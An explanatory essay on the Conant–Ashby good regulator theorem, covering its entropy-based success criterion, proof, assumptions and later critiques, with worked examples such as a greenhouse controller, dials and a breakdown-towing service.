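# The good regulator theorem's entropy criterion: success measured under a fixed distribution of system states

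## The 1970 theorem, its measure of success and its proof

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In this field, a regulator is anything that acts on a system to hold its outcomes steady against disturbance. Examples include a thermostat, an airport control tower, and the part of a cow's brain that keeps its blood at the right temperature. Roger Conant, an information engineer at the University of Illinois, and W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, published the theorem in a short paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They set out to show that modelling a system is a necessary part of regulating it well, and the paper's title states the conclusion they drew from the theorem.

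Engineers of the time already built models of what they wanted to control. Conant and Ashby mention models of air traffic around New York, the hormones of pregnant sheep and the flow of money among banking centres. But the engineers only hoped these models would help, and a sceptical sponsor could always reply that some other method was better. A proof that a model was necessary would settle that argument in the modeller's favour. Conant and Ashby thought it would also give brain science a theoretical basis, because a brain acts as a regulator to keep its owner alive and would therefore have to model its environment.

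Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, trace the idea through control theory, where it is called the internal model principle, and present-day cognitive science. Crutchfield, in *Requisite Complexity*, a commentary on the 1970 paper in a Santa Fe Institute volume of foundational works, sees today's research on complex systems as a revival and extension of cybernetics. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called the 1970 paper's title and summary possibly the most misleading Wentworth had ever seen on a mathematics paper.

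Much of the dispute over the theorem is about the word "model", but the word "good" matters just as much. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and computing it requires specifying how often each state of the system occurs. The theorem covers regulators that are good in this sense under one fixed set of frequencies.

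### States, actions and outcomes

A greenhouse is an example small enough to compute by hand. The system state, S, is the weather outside on a given day, which is frosty, mild or sunny. A controller responds with an action, R, which is to heat, idle or vent. The state and action together determine the outcome, Z, which is whether the air inside is cool, warm or hot. In this example, half of all days are frosty, a quarter are mild and a quarter are sunny.

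| Action | Frosty (probability 1/2) | Mild (1/4) | Sunny (1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | warm | hot | hot |
| Idle | cool | warm | hot |
| Vent | cool | warm | warm |

The body of the table is the outcome map ψ, so that Z = ψ(R, S). The fractions along the top are the probability distribution over states, p(S). A regulator is a rule for picking actions, and the rule may be random. For each state it gives a probability to each action, and p(R|S) denotes all these probabilities together. A regulator that never randomises can be described by a function h from states to actions, such as heat when frosty, idle when mild and vent when sunny.

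Once p(S), p(R|S) and ψ are in place, the probability of each outcome follows. One goes through every pair of action and state that leads to the outcome z and adds up the probabilities of those pairs:

p(z) = Σ p(s) p(r|s), summed over all pairs with ψ(r, s) = z.

Shannon entropy then turns the list of outcome probabilities into a single number:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

H(Z), measured in bits, is 0 when one outcome is certain, 1 when two outcomes are equally likely, and about 1.58 when three are. It rises as the probabilities become more even, and the whole proof depends on this property.

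A controller that idles every day gives cool air half the time, warm air a quarter of the time and hot air a quarter of the time, so the entropy H(Z) is 1.5 bits. A better controller vents on sunny days, idles on mild days, and heats or idles with equal probability on frosty days. The air is then warm three days in four and cool on the fourth, on average, and H(Z) is 0.81 bits. If the controller always heats on frosty days instead, the air is always warm and H(Z) is zero.

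The entropy of the outcome depends on the weather as well as on the controller. Suppose the greenhouse were in a place where 90% of days are frosty, 5% mild and 5% sunny. The controller that always idles would behave as before and the plants would be cold far more often, yet the entropy would fall from 1.5 bits to about 0.57 because the outcome would be easier to predict. A measure of success that depends on the probabilities of the states in this way is a distributional criterion.

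### Three measures of success

Conant and Ashby describe three measures of success, one of which is entropy. The measure they present first, at greatest length and with the most praise, does not involve probabilities.

Conant and Ashby took their formulation of regulation from a 1950 book by Sommerhoff, who described regulation with five variables. Z is the set of all events that may occur, good and bad. G is the subset of Z that contains the good ones. R is the set of events in the regulator, and S is the set of events in the rest of the system. D is the set of disturbances that tend to drive the outcome out of G. At an airport, D includes snow, changing demand and mechanical emergencies. S includes the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks, and R includes the events in the control tower.

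Their illustration is a hunter firing at a pheasant that flies past. The bird comes at one angle or another, the hunter happens to be in some posture, the wind blows from somewhere, the light falls from somewhere; all of this belongs to D. The variables in the hunter's brain make up R, the remaining dynamics of bird and gun make up S, and G contains the events in which the shot hits. The hunter is a good regulator if and only if the shot hits "for all values of D". In symbols, a disturbance d produces a system event φ(d) and a regulator event ρ(d), and the requirement is that

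ψ(ρ(d), φ(d)) lies in G for every d in D.

This is a worst-case criterion. A hunter who misses only in a freak gust that comes once in ten thousand shots is not a good regulator, because that gust counts as much as the usual breeze. Conant and Ashby wrote that the formulation had withstood twenty years of scrutiny and covered the great majority of accepted cases of regulation. Virgo and colleagues still use it, defining a good regulator by a set of good states that the system, if started suitably, never leaves.

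Conant and Ashby note that people sometimes judge regulation by whether the outcomes have a small root-mean-square on some numerical scale, meaning the square root of the average squared deviation. This is an average-case criterion because it weights each squared deviation by how often it occurs, and it applies only to numerical outcomes.

They adopt the remaining measure, the entropy H(Z), so for the rest of the paper successful regulation means that H(Z) is minimal. Their one stated reason is that entropy applies even to outcomes that an observer can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish that a trawler brings up or the amino-acid chain that a ribosome produces. Species can't be averaged, but a distribution over them still has an entropy.

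Conant and Ashby add that where a numerical scale exists, entropy and root-mean-square tend to be similar, since both are zero when the outcome is constant, though a mathematician can construct cases in which they differ. Such cases are easy to find. Suppose one heating system leaves a room a tenth of a degree too warm on half of all days and a tenth too cold on the other half, while another holds the exact target on ninety-nine days in a hundred and misses it by ten degrees on the hundredth. The steady system has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 degrees and an entropy of one bit. The erratic one has a root-mean-square error of one degree and an entropy of about 0.08 bits. If the goal is to stay within one degree of the target, the steady system always succeeds and the erratic one sometimes fails. Entropy alone still ranks the erratic system higher, because a rare enough failure adds little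 to entropy, however large the error.

The switch to entropy also removes the goal set G from the problem. H(Z) depends on the probabilities of the outcomes and not on which outcomes they are, so a greenhouse that is always cool scores as well as one that is always warm. One commenter under Wentworth's post considered this a serious fault and imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that fights the garbage succeeds only on some days. A regulator that does nothing gets garbage every day, so it has the lower entropy and counts as the good regulator. Another commenter replied that "good regulator" in the paper means good at keeping outcomes regular, and that Conant and Ashby never claimed that low entropy and high value coincide. This reply is right about the paper, but it also means that a regulator can meet the paper's criterion without producing desirable outcomes.

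Wentworth's own defence was that the designer may choose which variable to call the outcome. The designer first gives each result a utility, a number for how good it is, on a scale where no utility is above zero. The designer then attaches to each result a string of coin flips whose entropy in bits equals the utility with its sign reversed, so that worse results carry more flips. Keeping the entropy of this new variable low favours good results. A further commenter worked through the algebra and found that an exact match needs an extra term, which depends on the probability of the outcome and therefore on the regulator's behaviour. Wentworth granted that the 1970 proof does not cover the construction. The coin flips leave the outcome random even when the state and action are both fixed, and ψ in the 1970 set-up allows no such randomness.

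### What the regulator sees, and what the theorem states

Before stating the theorem, Conant and Ashby distinguish two ways in which information about a disturbance can reach a regulator. Under error control, it arrives only through the disturbance's effect on the system. For example, a centre in a cow's brain generates more heat only after the blood has cooled. Under cause control, the information comes from the disturbance itself. If someone drives ice-cold air past the cow, nerves in the skin detect the cold, and the temperature in the brain rises without falling first. Conant had argued in 1969 that error control can never reduce H(Z) to zero, because the regulator needs some remaining variation to respond to. Cause control can, in principle, and the 1970 paper concentrates on it.

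The mathematics goes further than either description by defining a regulator as p(R|S), a rule that takes the state itself as input, so the regulator knows exactly which state has occurred. Wentworth points out that this differs from the problem the paper opens with, in which the regulator receives some input and has to act on it, and that Conant and Ashby do not mention the change. Regulators that see only part of the system need separate treatment.

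For a given p(S) and ψ, a regulator is optimal if no other regulator achieves a lower H(Z). The theorem concerns the simplest optimal regulator of a "reguland", the paper's word for the regulated system. Conant and Ashby write that this regulator's actions "are related to the events S by a mapping" h from S to R or, less formally, are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping h". Whether to call such a mapping a "model" is a question of interpretation that does not affect the proof.

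The proof begins with a lemma showing that, under an optimal regulator, the system's state determines the outcome. The simplicity condition then ensures that the state also determines the regulator's action.

### The lemma: one state, one outcome

Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes takes action r₁ and sometimes r₂ in some state s. According to the lemma, the two actions must lead to the same outcome in that state. Conant and Ashby prove this by contradiction.

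Suppose they lead to different outcomes, z₁ and z₂. Let a and b be the total probabilities of z₁ and z₂ across all states, with a ≥ b. Now suppose the regulator takes r₁ a little more often and r₂ a little less often in state s, and behaves as before in every other state. This moves some probability Δ from the pair (r₂, s) to the pair (r₁, s). The probability of z₁ becomes a + Δ, that of z₂ becomes b − Δ, and every other outcome keeps its probability. The probability of s also stays the same, because only its division between the two actions has changed.

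Only two terms of the entropy sum are affected. Differentiating them with respect to Δ gives

dH/dΔ = log₂((b − Δ)/(a + Δ)).

For any positive Δ the fraction is below one and its logarithm is negative, so the entropy falls. The altered regulator therefore has a lower H(Z) than the original, which contradicts the assumption that the original was optimal and proves the lemma. The argument also holds when a equals b, because the slope is zero at the starting point but negative immediately afterwards, whichever action the regulator shifts towards. In Wentworth's informal version, a regulator that could produce either of two outcomes in a given state does better by always producing the more likely one. In a tie it can pick either, because the one it picks becomes more likely.

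The greenhouse controller that tosses a coin on frosty days illustrates the lemma. On those days, heating gives warm air and idling gives cool air. Across all days, warm air has probability 3/4 and cool air 1/4. If the controller heats on three frosty days in four instead of two, the probabilities become 7/8 and 1/8, and H(Z) falls from 0.81 to 0.54 bits. If it heats on every frosty day, H(Z) falls to zero.

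The distribution p(S) enters this argument partly through the size of Δ, which cannot exceed p(s)p(r₂|s), the probability that the state occurs and the regulator takes the action it will give up. In a rare state, little probability can be moved, so moving it reduces entropy only slightly. A state of probability zero has none to move, so the lemma's proof places no condition on states that never occur.

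The direction of the shift that lowers entropy also depends on how often each state occurs and on what the regulator does in all of them, because these determine which outcome is likelier. Suppose a controller heats on one frosty day in five and idles on the rest, and keeps the air warm on mild and sunny days. When half of all days are frosty, the air is warm with probability 0.6, and shifting towards heating lowers entropy. When nine days in ten are frosty, the air is cool with probability 0.72, and shifting towards idling lowers entropy. The same small change to what the controller does on frosty days can therefore improve its score in one climate and worsen it in the other. Wentworth also notes that, when a regulator minimises entropy, the best choice for one input can depend on the choices made for others, which does not happen when it maximises expected utility.

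The second climate also shows a limit of the lemma, which rules out regulators that mix different outcomes in one state but does not identify the best of those that remain. If the shift continues until the controller always idles in frost, H(Z) drops from about 0.86 to 0.47 bits. The controller then produces a single outcome in each state, as the lemma requires, but it is still not optimal, because always heating in frost would reduce H(Z) to zero.

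### From random actions to a map

An optimal regulator may still behave randomly if the randomness doesn't affect the outcome. On a mild day, idling and venting both leave the greenhouse warm. A controller that heats in frost, vents in sunshine and chooses randomly between idling and venting on mild days achieves an outcome entropy of zero, the lowest possible. Its behaviour is not a function from states to actions, because the mild state can lead to either action.

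Conant and Ashby use the word "simplest" for this step. By the lemma, all the actions an optimal regulator ever takes in a given state produce the same outcome. Giving any one of them probability one and the others probability zero therefore leaves p(Z) unchanged. Doing this in every state produces a regulator whose probabilities are all ones and zeros, which is a map h from S to R. The entropy of Z is still minimal, and this completes the proof.

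In this proof, a regulator is "simplest" if it has no unnecessary randomness, regardless of how long its description is or how many distinct actions it uses. The greenhouse has two optimal regulators that are simplest in this sense, although one uses three actions and the other uses two. The first heats in frost, idles on mild days and vents in sunshine. The second heats in frost and vents on both mild and sunny days.

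A modern reader could prove the same result more briefly. For a fixed p(S), the outcome probabilities are linear in the regulator's probabilities, and entropy is a concave function of the outcome probabilities. The set of all regulators is a region with flat sides and corners, and a concave function on such a region takes its minimum at a corner. The corners are the regulators that never randomise, which are the maps from states to actions. With finitely many states and actions, some map is therefore always optimal and can be found by checking them all. The greenhouse has 27 maps from its three states to its three actions, and the two just described are the only ones with zero entropy. Conant and Ashby themselves note that a search for the best regulator need only consider mappings from S to R.

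Conant and Ashby also acknowledge that the theorem proves less than the paper's title claims, in their comments after the proof. Some optimal regulators are not models even by their definition, and their objection to these regulators is that they are all "unnecessarily complex". Virgo and colleagues' first criticism is that the title makes a claim about every good regulator, while the theorem establishes it only for those without the superfluous randomness.

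### The assumptions

The paper describes the theorem's conditions as very broad. Its definitions do not require linearity, continuity or a numerical scale, but four assumptions remain.

- **A fixed p(S).** There is a probability distribution over the states, it gives their relative frequencies, and it stays the same whatever the regulator does. Without it the measure of success has no value at all. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, makes the general point that Shannon's entropy is undefined until someone specifies a distribution, and uses it to motivate a version of the theorem that needs none.
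- **Full knowledge of the state.** The regulator can respond differently to any two states. If it could not tell frost from sunshine, many of the 27 maps would be out of its reach, including both of the optimal ones.
- **A deterministic outcome map.** The same action in the same state always gives the same outcome. Wentworth notes that one can always secure this by counting any leftover randomness as part of the state. Under full knowledge, however, the regulator would then have to see that randomness before acting, which is a great deal to ask of a greenhouse controller if the randomness is next hour's wind.
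- **A unique minimal p(Z).** All optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. A slightly different greenhouse, in which the controller could keep the air always warm or always cool, would violate this, since both policies have an entropy of zero. Conant and Ashby say that they assume uniqueness only to keep the proof short. They seem to be right, because both steps alter one regulator at a time and never compare the outcome distributions of two optimal ones.

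Conant and Ashby relax only one of the four assumptions, that p(S) is fixed. They write that if the system's statistics drift slowly, the theorem holds over any period in which p(S) is roughly constant. As p(S) changes, "the mapping h will change appropriately", and a system that varies over time will need a model that varies with it.

They present this as an extension of the theorem's reach, but it also implies that h depends on how often each state occurs. Even if the states, the actions and the outcome map stay the same, the best action in a given state may change because some states have become more common and others less. The greenhouse doesn't have this problem. Its optimal maps produce warm air in every state, so their entropy is zero in any climate, and a change in the weather gives no reason to replace them. The problem arises in systems where no map yields the same outcome in every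 state. Some spread of outcomes is then unavoidable, and which spread is smallest depends partly on the frequencies of the states.

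## What the regulator is forced to be a model of

The 1970 proof gives a map h from states to actions, and Conant and Ashby call a regulator that follows such a map a model of the system. The task determines how much information about the system the map must preserve, and for some tasks it need not preserve any.

A dial has four positions, numbered 0 to 3, and its pointer is equally likely to start at any of them. The starting position is the state S, which has an entropy of 2 bits. Three versions of the dial differ in what the regulator can do and in what counts as the outcome.

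- **Reset dial.** The regulator can press a button that sends the pointer to 0, or it can leave the pointer alone. The outcome is the final position.
- **Turning dial.** The regulator turns the pointer forward by 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps, and the pointer passes from 3 back to 0. The outcome is the final position, so ψ(r, s) = r + s modulo 4, meaning the remainder after dividing the sum by 4.
- **Coloured dial.** Positions 0 and 2 are black, and positions 1 and 3 are white. The regulator can leave the pointer alone or turn it by one step. The outcome is the colour on which it ends.

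In each version, some map keeps the outcome constant, which makes H(Z) zero. The table gives one such map for each dial and the information the action carries about the state, I(R; S) = H(S) − H(S|R). Here H(S|R) is the average uncertainty about the state left for an observer who sees only the action.

| Dial | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Information about S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
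| Reset | press | press | press | press | 0 bits |
| Turning | 0 steps | 3 steps | 2 steps | 1 step | 2 bits |
| Coloured | leave | turn | leave | turn | 1 bit |

The reset dial has two optimal maps. One is constant, and the other leaves the pointer alone at 0 and presses the button everywhere else. An observer of the second regulator learns whether the pointer started at 0, which is 0.81 bits of information, but this information doesn't improve the outcome. Both maps are "simplest" in Conant and Ashby's sense, because neither randomises. The greenhouse's optimal maps also differ in how much information they carry about the weather, with 1.5 bits in the three-action map and only 1 in the two-action map. A task therefore forces a regulator to carry only as much information as the least informative optimal map does.

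The turning dial leaves no slack. The regulator could aim for a position other than 0, but it would still need a different turn for each starting position, because the same turn takes two different starts to two different ends. The map has to be one-to-one. The dial also puts a price on knowing less. For any given turn, each start leads to its own end, so whatever the action fails to reveal about the start reappears as uncertainty in the outcome:

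H(Z) ≥ H(Z|R) = H(S|R) = 2 − I(R; S).

A regulator whose action carries one bit of information about the state leaves at least one bit of entropy in the outcome, and a regulator that always makes the same turn leaves two bits.

On the coloured dial, the regulator could also aim for white by swapping its two actions. Either way, the map merges positions 0 and 2, and likewise 1 and 3, because the two positions in each pair require the same action.

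### What the map can leave out

An optimal map has to distinguish between states that require different actions, but it need not contain the outcome map ψ. Suppose someone rewires the turning dial so that any turn that would miss 0 returns the pointer to where it started. The map in the table is still optimal, although most actions now have different results. The map lists the action to take in each state and doesn't include what the other actions would have done.

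The regulator's map need not contain the system's dynamics either. Suppose one four-position dial moves forward one position every day, while another lands on a random position every day. Over a long period, both dials start from each position a quarter of the time, and the same map is optimal for both. A person who had only the map could not predict tomorrow's position on either dial. The theorem treats the state as a single draw from p(S), and its proof does not use how one state follows another.

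The map also doesn't have to contain p(S), the frequencies of the system's states. Like the greenhouse's best maps, the turning dial's map keeps the outcome constant whatever those frequencies are. Even when changing the frequencies changes the best map, the map only assigns actions to states, without including how often each state occurs.

An observer who knows that a map performs well can infer more from it. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) says that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) contains an implicit world model when someone who knows the policy performs well can extract a model of the world from it. The paper adds that a policy optimal for a single reward does not contain the full information about its environment. In the example of the rewired dial, someone who knows that the map is optimal can infer that its turns keep the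 outcome steady, but cannot tell the original dial from the rewired one.

### What Conant and Ashby meant by "model"

Conant and Ashby found regulation fairly easy to define, but found it very hard to define a model. Their first example is a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, which shrinks all three dimensions by the same factor of about a hundred. A relief model of Switzerland may exaggerate the heights, a Mercator map distorts distances, and a subway map keeps only the connections. One of their working models is a network in which the flow of electrons matches the flow of underground water in Arizona. They could find no "natural boundary dividing model from non-model" among such examples.

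They then turned to algebra, where a homomorphism is a map from one structure to another that preserves how the parts combine, even if it merges some of them. Sending each position on the dial to its colour is a homomorphism. Turning the pointer one step changes its colour and turning it two steps does not, so the starting colour and the number of steps determine the final colour, whatever the exact position. A homomorphism that merges nothing and covers the whole of the second structure is an isomorphism, and the two structures are then the same apart from their labels. For machines, Conant and Ashby cite a definition with three maps, one each for internal states, inputs and outputs, under which corresponding inputs lead through corresponding states to corresponding outputs.

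The theorem itself uses much less than this. Its states are a set with probabilities attached and no operation for h to preserve, so any function from states to actions qualifies, including a constant one. Yet according to the paper's abstract, the regulator "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". This fits the turning dial, where h is one-to-one, but not the reset dial or the coloured one.

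Conant and Ashby do claim something stronger for regulators that share an input with the system. Suppose a push sets the pointer, with eight possible strengths from 0 to 7, and a push of strength d leaves the pointer at d modulo 4. If the regulator receives the pointer's position, it only has to convert positions into turns. If it receives the strength of the push instead, it has to respond to pushes 1 and 5 with the same turn, because both leave the pointer at 1. The regulator must group the pushes in the way the dial does. In the notation of the hunter example, where φ(d) is the system's response to a disturbance and ρ(d) is the regulator's,

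ρ(d) = h(φ(d)) for every d.

This is why they write that with a common input "the modelling is stronger". The regulator's responses have to reproduce part of the system's behaviour, and on the turning dial they reproduce all of it except for a change of labels. On the reset dial, h can be constant, and then the regulator can ignore the push as well.

Wentworth thinks Conant and Ashby intended this result, and notes that the proof still works for a regulator that receives some other input, provided that input determines the state. The regulator's action must then be a function of the state. This makes the claim less empty, because the regulator no longer receives the state it is supposed to model.

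### Is the result trivial?

The easier complaint concerns the word "every" in the paper's title. Virgo and colleagues credit Wentworth and the mathematician John Baez, who blogged about the theorem in 2016, with raising it earlier. Baez got stuck on the paper's notation and eventually offered a guess at the core of the theorem. Ruffini likewise reports complaints that the definitions are loose and that the proof does not clearly establish the main claim.

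The complaint about "model" is harder to answer. Wentworth calls the paper's notion "rather silly" because a regulator that copies the state to its output would count as a model of a system of any complexity. People who make models usually reconstruct a system's variables, parameters or structure from partial information, which a regulator that copies its input doesn't do.

The constant map, in which the regulator does the same thing in every state, is an even more awkward case. A brick resting on the button of the reset dial is an optimal regulator and never randomises, so by the theorem's definition it is a model of the dial. It is also a model of every other system in which holding down one button is enough, so we learn very little about any of them by calling it a model.

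Conant and Ashby admit that one might seem able to make almost any claim true, including the one in their title, "simply by adjusting the definitions". They reply that the case they picked out is enough of a whole to deserve its own statement. That is a reasonable defence of proving the theorem, but it doesn't show that "model" is the right word for h.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) face the same difficulty in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* and deal with it more thoroughly. They define a model as a simplified image of the world that one can read from a network's internal activity. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner's network might hold the robot's position on a floor plan of the room. If any function could be used to read the model, almost anything would contain one, so they allow only functions from a simple class chosen in advance, such as linear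 ones. They also call a model "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input data, a kind of test that the 1970 definition lacks. A regulator that copies its input fails this test, because anything that can be read from the copy can be read just as simply from the input.

Perhaps the best defence of the theorem is that a trivial task ought to come with a trivial model. Virgo and colleagues make this argument for their own theorem, in which an observer attributes to the regulator beliefs about the state of its environment. A doorstop, for example, does its job just by existing. An observer can attribute a belief to it, but the belief never changes, and Virgo and colleagues see little reason to take it seriously. A detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects is at the other extreme, because the attributed beliefs change with every clue. They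 argue that any theorem of the form "every good regulator has a model" must cover both cases, and can do so by letting models be more or less trivial.

The same reply works for the three dials. The brick on the reset dial has a 0-bit model, which is all the task requires, and the turning dial requires the full 2 bits. But accepting this reply means giving up the advice that Conant and Ashby drew from the theorem, that model-making had gone from "optional to compulsory". A designer who started by building a model of the reset dial would be wasting time. Virgo and colleagues also reject the corresponding advice for their own theorem.

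*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) offers a more generous reading. It places models on a continuum, from explicit ones to minimal ones built into an organism's body and habits, and holds that simple organisms need models only good enough for simple strategies. This fits the dials well, but the paper also argues that the most important predictions are about the consequences of action. In the 1970 set-up, ψ gives those consequences, and an optimal map can leave ψ out.

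Crutchfield rereads the 1970 paper in the light of later advances in nonlinear dynamics, information theory and computational mechanics, the study of how physical processes store and transform information. On this reading, the paper matters as an early step in a programme that others have since continued. Li and colleagues say that the paper's spirit has inspired many people and that its use of isomorphism is a reference point for their own definition, but they think the theorem rests on premises that rarely hold in the real world. The fairest case for the paper seems to be that its question is still a good one, even though its theorem is weak.

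### Being a model, containing one and behaving as if

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three claims. The claim that a regulator *is* a model, in Conant and Ashby's sense, means that its actions are a function of the system's states. The claim that it *contains* a model is about its internal parts. The claim that it behaves *as if* it used a model compares its behaviour with that of a regulator that works out the system's state before acting.

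The theorem establishes only that the simplest optimal regulator is a model, but people often restate it as saying that the regulator contains one. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the view that minds are computations, gives the theorem as the claim that every good regulator "must contain a model". It accepts this claim entirely, while denying that it supports machine consciousness. The paper could have conceded less, because the probabilities p(R|S) describe what the regulator does in each state, and two devices with the same p(R|S) can have nothing in common inside.

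Conant and Ashby needed the stronger claim when they turned to the brain. They hoped for a theory that would predict "modes of brain operation" for experimenters to look for. An experimenter who examines a brain is looking for a model inside it, and a map from states to actions gives no information about what that model would look like.

Control theory does have a result about a controller's internal parts, the internal model principle, which Wonham (2018) states in two assertions. If a controller works from error feedback and regulates perfectly, it has an internal model. If regulation stays perfect under small changes to the system, the controller must have both error feedback and an internal model. For example, when a controller cancels a steady vibration completely, the error is zero and the feedback no longer contains any trace of the vibration, so the controller has to generate the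 cancelling motion from its own internal states. This model has dynamics, which h lacks. The principle's conditions also differ from those of the good regulator theorem, and an explainer, *The Internal Model Principle*, warns that in the usual one-line summary "every word needs a footnote".

In Wentworth's improved version of the 1970 theorem, when the input determines the state, a simplest optimal regulator behaves as if it first reconstructs the state and then acts on it alone. The regulator need not work this way internally. For the dial with eight strengths of push, one device might calculate the pointer's position and then choose a turn, while another looks up the turn in a list of eight entries, and both make the same turn after every push. Li and colleagues give a similar example, a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a table of move sequences, and say that it would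 be unhelpful to credit this program with a model of the game. This matters to them because it may determine whether good performance carries over to inputs outside the test distribution.

Virgo and colleagues make a different kind of as-if claim. In their theorem the model is part of an interpretation that an observer may adopt, and another observer may attribute different beliefs and goals to the same device. The interpretation must still fit the device's behaviour, and that fit is a real property of the device. They call this "having a model", though they concede that other writers might call it being one. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a link between the control-theoretic notion of a model and the Bayesian one, in which a system's internal states stand for beliefs. They stress that the two notions are quite different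 to begin with. Virgo and colleagues read that work as showing that being a model implies having one, in senses close to their own. The implication holds only if "being a model" includes matching how the system changes over time, which a bare map from states to actions does not do.

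## A three-state example in which the best regulator depends on how often each state occurs

In the greenhouse and three-dial examples, some map gives the same outcome in every state, and that map is optimal no matter how often each state occurs. The frequencies can change which map is best only when no single outcome can be produced in every state and there are at least three states.

A breakdown service covers three roads that join the towns a, b and c in a triangle. When a car breaks down, the service tows it clockwise or anticlockwise to the town at that end of the road. The state S is the road where the car broke down, the action R is the direction of the tow, and the outcome Z is the town where the car ends up.

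| Action | s1 (road a–b) | s2 (road a–c) | s3 (road b–c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | b | a | c |
| Anticlockwise | a | c | b |

Any two of the roads meet at a town, but no town lies on all three, so H(Z) cannot be zero while cars break down on every road. Suppose 50% of breakdowns happen on s1, 30% on s2 and 20% on s3. Then a new bypass shifts traffic, and the shares become 20%, 30% and 50%. Each row of the next table shows one of the eight possible maps, listing the town where it sends cars from each road.

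| s1 | s2 | s3 | H(Z) before the bypass (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | H(Z) after it (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | b | **0.722** | 1.000 |
| a | a | c | **0.722** | 1.000 |
| b | a | b | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| b | c | b | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| a | c | c | 1.000 | **0.722** |
| b | c | c | 1.000 | **0.722** |
| a | c | b | 1.485 | 1.485 |
| b | a | c | 1.485 | 1.485 |

Before the bypass, the best maps send the cars from s1 and s2 to a. Four cars in five end up there, so H(Z) = 0.8 log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 log₂(1/0.2) = 0.722 bits. After the bypass, the best maps send the cars from s2 and s3 to c, and the entropy is again 0.722 bits. The right action in s2 has changed from clockwise to anticlockwise, although ψ is the same, s2 still has 30% of the breakdowns, and only the traffic on the other two roads has changed. If the service kept its old map, its cars would now split evenly between two towns, and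 the entropy would be 1 bit.

The best regulator always maps the two most probable states to the outcome they share, so a small change in the probabilities can change the best action. When s1, s2 and s3 have probabilities of 41%, 30% and 29%, the regulator should map s1 to a. When the probabilities are 39%, 30% and 31%, it should map s1 to b, because s2 is now the least probable state. Just after this switch, the old regulator is only slightly worse than the new one, with an outcome entropy of 0.893 bits compared with 0.881.

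Someone who knows ψ and knows that the service's map is optimal can use the map to work out which road is quietest, but not how much quieter it is than the others. The best maps for the greenhouse and the dials give no such information about p(S).

### When one map is best for every distribution

The 1970 proof works for any p(S), but a map that is optimal for one p(S) may not stay optimal when p(S) changes, as the breakdown service shows. A map that gives the same outcome in every state does stay optimal. Readers sometimes conclude that every optimal map does, but Conant and Ashby did not claim this. They said that if the statistics changed slowly, h would change with p(S).

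A map is optimal for every p(S) if and only if it gives the same outcome to every pair of states that could share one. The condition is necessary because a map that gives such a pair different outcomes is not optimal when nearly all the probability is split evenly between those two states. Its outcome entropy is then about one bit, while a map that gives them the same outcome has almost none.

The condition is sufficient because merging outcomes never raises entropy. Suppose a map gives the same outcome to every pair of states that could share one. Any other map sorts the states into groups, each with its own outcome. The first map keeps each group together and at most merges some of them, so its entropy is no higher, whatever p(S) is. In the triangle, every pair of roads could share a town, so a map that was best for every p(S) would have to send all three roads to the same town, and no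 such map exists.

### Two equally good outcomes for the road left over

Before the bypass, the cars from s3 can go to either b or c, and the entropy is 0.722 bits either way. The outcome distributions differ, since one has 20% of cars in b and the other has 20% in c. The p(Z) that minimizes entropy is therefore not unique, which violates one of the 1970 paper's assumptions.

The lemma about one outcome per state still holds. If the service tossed a coin for each car from s3, the three towns would receive 80%, 10% and 10% of the cars, and the entropy would rise to 0.922 bits. Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves this in general from the concavity of entropy. When two actions lead to different outcome distributions with equal entropy, any random mixture of the two has higher entropy than either action alone.

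### Each state follows the others

To find the best outcome for one state, hold the regulator's choices in all the other states fixed. Let W(z) be the probability that outcome z receives from those other states, and let f(x) = x log₂(1/x) be the contribution to entropy of an outcome with probability x. Sending state s to outcome z raises the entropy by

f(W(z) + p(s)) − f(W(z)).

The slope of f falls as x grows, so this increase is smallest where W(z) is largest. Each state should therefore go to the reachable outcome that already has the most probability from the other states. For s2 before the bypass, town a already has the 50% of cars that come from s1, while c has at most the 20% that come from s3. After the bypass, these percentages are swapped.

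It matters that the rule leaves out the state's own contribution. In the frostier climate considered earlier, a controller that usually idles in frost makes cool air the most likely outcome overall. But days without frost produce only warm air, so the rule correctly selects heating in frost.

Satisfying this rule in every state is necessary but not sufficient for a map to be optimal. Before the bypass, the service could send the cars from s1 and s3 to b and those from s2 to c, which gives an entropy of 0.881 bits. No change on a single road would lower the entropy. To reach 0.722 bits, the service has to redirect the cars from s2 to a, which leaves the entropy unchanged, and then redirect those from s1 to a as well.

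Harwood attributes this interdependence to the fact that several distributions with low entropy can mix into one with high entropy. A regulator therefore has to take account of what it does in other "branches", meaning the other states that might have occurred. In the breakdown service, the road determines the town under every map, so each road taken separately gives zero entropy, and all the entropy in the table comes from pooling the roads.

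*Stochastic Games with Distributional Entropy Objectives* (Krishna, Latha and colleagues, 2026) examines the same difference in a more general setting, where two players push the entropy of a distribution in opposite directions. When a payoff is linear in the probabilities, averaging over random events before computing the payoff gives the same result as averaging afterwards. With entropy, averaging first gives a higher value unless the random events all lead to the same distribution. The 1970 criterion averages over the states first, which is why p(S) can affect the choice of map.

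### Entropy as an average code length

Entropy can be written as an average over states, even though it may not look like an average loss. Suppose the service reports each car's destination to its head office in binary code. A codeword of ℓ bits for town z corresponds to a probability q(z) = 2^(−ℓ), so the codeword's length is log₂(1/q(z)). The lengths need not be whole numbers, because the service can encode many cars' destinations together.

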